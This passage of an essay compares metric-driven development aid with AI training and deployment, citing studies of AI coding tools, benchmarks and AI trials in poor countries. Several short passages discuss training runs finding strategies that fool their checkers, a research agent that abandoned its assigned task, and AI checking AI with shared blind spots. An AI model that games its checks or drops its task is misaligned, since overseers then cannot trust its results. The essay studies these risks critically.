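DFID far exceeded its target for attended births and fell far short of its target for saving newborn lives. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence of a similar gap in AI. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The study matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately.

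| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The rise in commits is therefore 180 per cent, and the rise in releases is 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a stage needs incoming work and human effort in nearly fixed proportions. If both inputs start at 1, the standard formula with their estimates is

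output of a stage = (0.75 × incoming work⁻³ + 0.25 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

In Demirer and colleagues' model, if incoming work at one stage triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 53 per cent. Even unlimited incoming work would raise it by only 59 per cent. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228 per cent, which after five such stages gives about 9 per cent more releases in the model, compared with a measured increase of 10 per cent. Demirer and colleagues chose the model's values to fit those results, so the match isn't a test of the model, which they call highly stylised.

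Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. They conclude that consumers aren't finding apps that suit them better. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because if monthly releases rose from 40,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 14,000.

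*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) similarly estimates that AI writes about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 per cent.

These results fit the prediction, but they may have little to do with measurability. Human reviewers would be a bottleneck even if nobody counted commits. Measurability bias would come in if managers rewarded commits, or if a company quoted the 180 per cent as its gain in productivity. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use. They think releases and use may lag less behind commits as agents take over later stages. If releases and use caught up over the next few years, the prediction would have failed.

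### People will oversell success in one setting to others

Contract teachers helped Kenyan pupils when a charity ran the programme and made no difference when the government did. AI results also vary between settings, and have been much stronger on maths problems with known answers than in open-ended research. Demirer and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19 per cent, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

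Overselling requires a false promise, so variation alone isn't enough. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. To test the prediction, researchers could record what AI companies and their customers expect each time a tool moves to a new country or industry, then compare those forecasts with the outcomes. If the forecasts were too low as often as they were too high, the prediction would be wrong.

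### Scores will prove less solid than they look

The published cost estimate for deworming was badly wrong for five years before GiveWell checked it. When researchers retested AI models on a school maths contest, most scored lower than reported. Lines of code are also a weak measure, because AI agents tend to write longer code than they need to.

But errors don't always raise a model's score. Faulty problems probably lowered the early FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI also corrected the hardest problems within about a year, much faster than economists corrected the deworming study. The prediction would be wrong if outsiders retested 50 published scores on fresh questions and found only small differences, with about as many scores rising as falling.

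### What aid's remedies suggest

Rubrics resemble the DALY because both use weights to combine good and bad things into one number. Changing the weight for blindness altered how valuable cataract surgery looked, and outsiders could spot similar problems in rubrics if developers published the weights. But leaving a harm out of a rubric is more dangerous than leaving it out of a DALY, because training changes the model to suit the rubric and may increase the harm, whereas a DALY ranking doesn't change the surgery.

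Long-shot research resembles hits-based giving. Catalini and colleagues advise investors to fund valuable work that nobody can measure yet, especially work that makes checking possible. A research funder can follow this advice, though, as with hits-based giving, 20 failures would reveal little about the funder's judgement. The advice doesn't work for training a model, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

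Quick expert feedback is the AI counterpart of PDIA. The research agent that abandoned its search for a detector within fourteen hours might have gone back to work if an expert had checked on it for fifteen minutes twice a day, a total of three hours over the six days. Reviewing the finished paper would take longer and come too late. But experts who judge a project every few hours may favour work that looks good early, much as PDIA's facilitators had to judge teams by proxies.

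### Where the comparison fails

A dollar spent on bed nets can't also pay for courts, but a model that practises one skill may improve at others. Small models trained on chat questions, for example, also got better at maths and code. If skills spread this widely in the largest models, a bias towards checkable tasks will do much less harm in training than in a budget. But bad habits, such as guessing when a model doesn't know the answer, can spread too.

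AI may also make checking cheaper. A ministry could never pay people to read every court judgment in the country, but it could pay for an AI model to do so. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI extends what people can measure, but still expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen. That result depends heavily on their assumptions, because computing power lowers the cost of doing a task in their model but doesn't appear in their formula for the cost of checking one. They also warn that when AI checks AI, the two may share blind spots and create false confidence. And they worry about who will do the checking in future, since people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

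*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful about some kinds of work. If the difficulty of checking AI's work holds back many profitable uses, companies have good reason to solve the problem. Aid agencies never faced comparable commercial pressure to find a good measure of how fair courts are. But companies' efforts may not help enough with research on keeping AI systems under control and faithful to people's intentions, because some of that research is unusually hard to judge and better ways of checking it could come too late.

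AI training can try far more strategies than an aid official can, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one strategy in 100,000 fools whoever is checking the results. An official who tries ten strategies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one that does. A training run that tries a million will find about ten. Training doesn't choose strategies at random, so the real odds could be better or worse, but a loophole that would be harmless in an aid programme may matter a great deal in training.

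Customers can complain or leave, which people who receive aid mostly can't. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to work out his best diet and told his wife to feed him whatever it recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig was the one eating the food, so he could easily tell that the calculation had left something out.

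Customers can't notice everything, though. People arguing with an AI could barely tell when its claims were false. Catalini and colleagues point out that companies may also deploy AI that nobody has checked, because they keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Competition could strengthen the bias too. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a critique of Christiano's account, a commenter defends the account by arguing that organisations with easily measured goals outcompete the rest. Aid offers little support for this, since USAID lost its independence despite an excellent record of complying with the law on measuring results.

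Trials and rankings also steered only a small share of aid, and DFID's staff often ignored their own value-for-money figures. Officials could use their judgement or follow politics instead. In AI training, by contrast, the reward affects every adjustment to the model. If weak pressure from metrics distorted aid only modestly, that gives little reassurance about the much stronger pressure in AI.

### Trials of AI in poor countries

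Economists are now testing AI with randomised trials, the method that started the argument over aid. In the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), Tim Ohlenburg and four colleagues searched two registries where economists record their plans and found that the AI share of new trials had risen from one in thirty to about one in five in under four years. The share is lower in poorer countries but rising as steeply. They counted any study whose description contained terms such as "machine learning", so some may have used AI only to analyse data. Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials and programme evaluations, though not all of them will be about AI.

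Ohlenburg and colleagues fear a wave of "one-and-done" projects that are out of date before anyone can read the results. The planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models. By the time a ministry reads the report, it may be unable to buy the model the researchers tested. Hanney, one of Ohlenburg's co-authors, has a broader objection in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*. He thinks trials will teach economists something useful about particular tools, but doubts they suit the big questions about AI. Moss's list of things trials can't reveal includes how a poor country should create economic opportunities from AI and the demand for data centres. Karlan, in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor*, answers that the same dispute keeps returning because people don't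 make clear which methods serve which goals.

The comparison group is a problem as well. Suppose a tutoring app raises marks by 0.30 standard deviations, and half of the pupils without it use a free chatbot that raises theirs by 0.20. The trial will report

0.30 − (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20

A minister deciding whether to buy the app needs that figure, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what AI does for pupils. It would also change again as more pupils found the chatbot.

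Some trials are fast enough to be useful. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI and Google DeepMind, with the education ministry's support, tested guided learning with AI on more than 1,700 pupils in junior secondary maths. Marks rose by 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks, though Ohlenburg and colleagues say it's unclear whether the programme was cheap to run. McDonnell's *Learning at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes permanent trial networks for health products, so that researchers needn't set up a new study for each one. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends starting with a full impact evaluation, testing each change quickly, with proxies where necessary, and running another full evaluation once enough has changed. This combines a trial with something close to PDIA, and the later evaluation, if somebody pays for it, would show whether a proxy had stopped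 tracking the goal.

AI could make evaluation harder to afford. Many funders cap evaluation at a fixed share of a programme's budget. If AI cuts the cost of a programme from $1 million to $200,000 and the cap is 10 per cent, the maximum evaluation budget falls from $100,000 to $20,000, while interviewing pupils costs as much as before. Ohlenburg and colleagues also worry that differences between the teams running AI programmes may matter more than differences between the programmes.

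Governments take part in 10.7 per cent of registered AI trials, compared with 14.1 per cent of all trials, although a tool is unlikely to reach a whole country without them. Uganda's government became so tired of scattered mobile-phone health pilots that it halted new ones in 2012. Ohlenburg and colleagues suggest adding a third group to each trial that gets the version a government could realistically offer, with a cheaper model or an ordinary official in charge. Researchers could then find out at the start whether a programme still works when a ministry runs it, since Kenya's contract-teacher programme did not.
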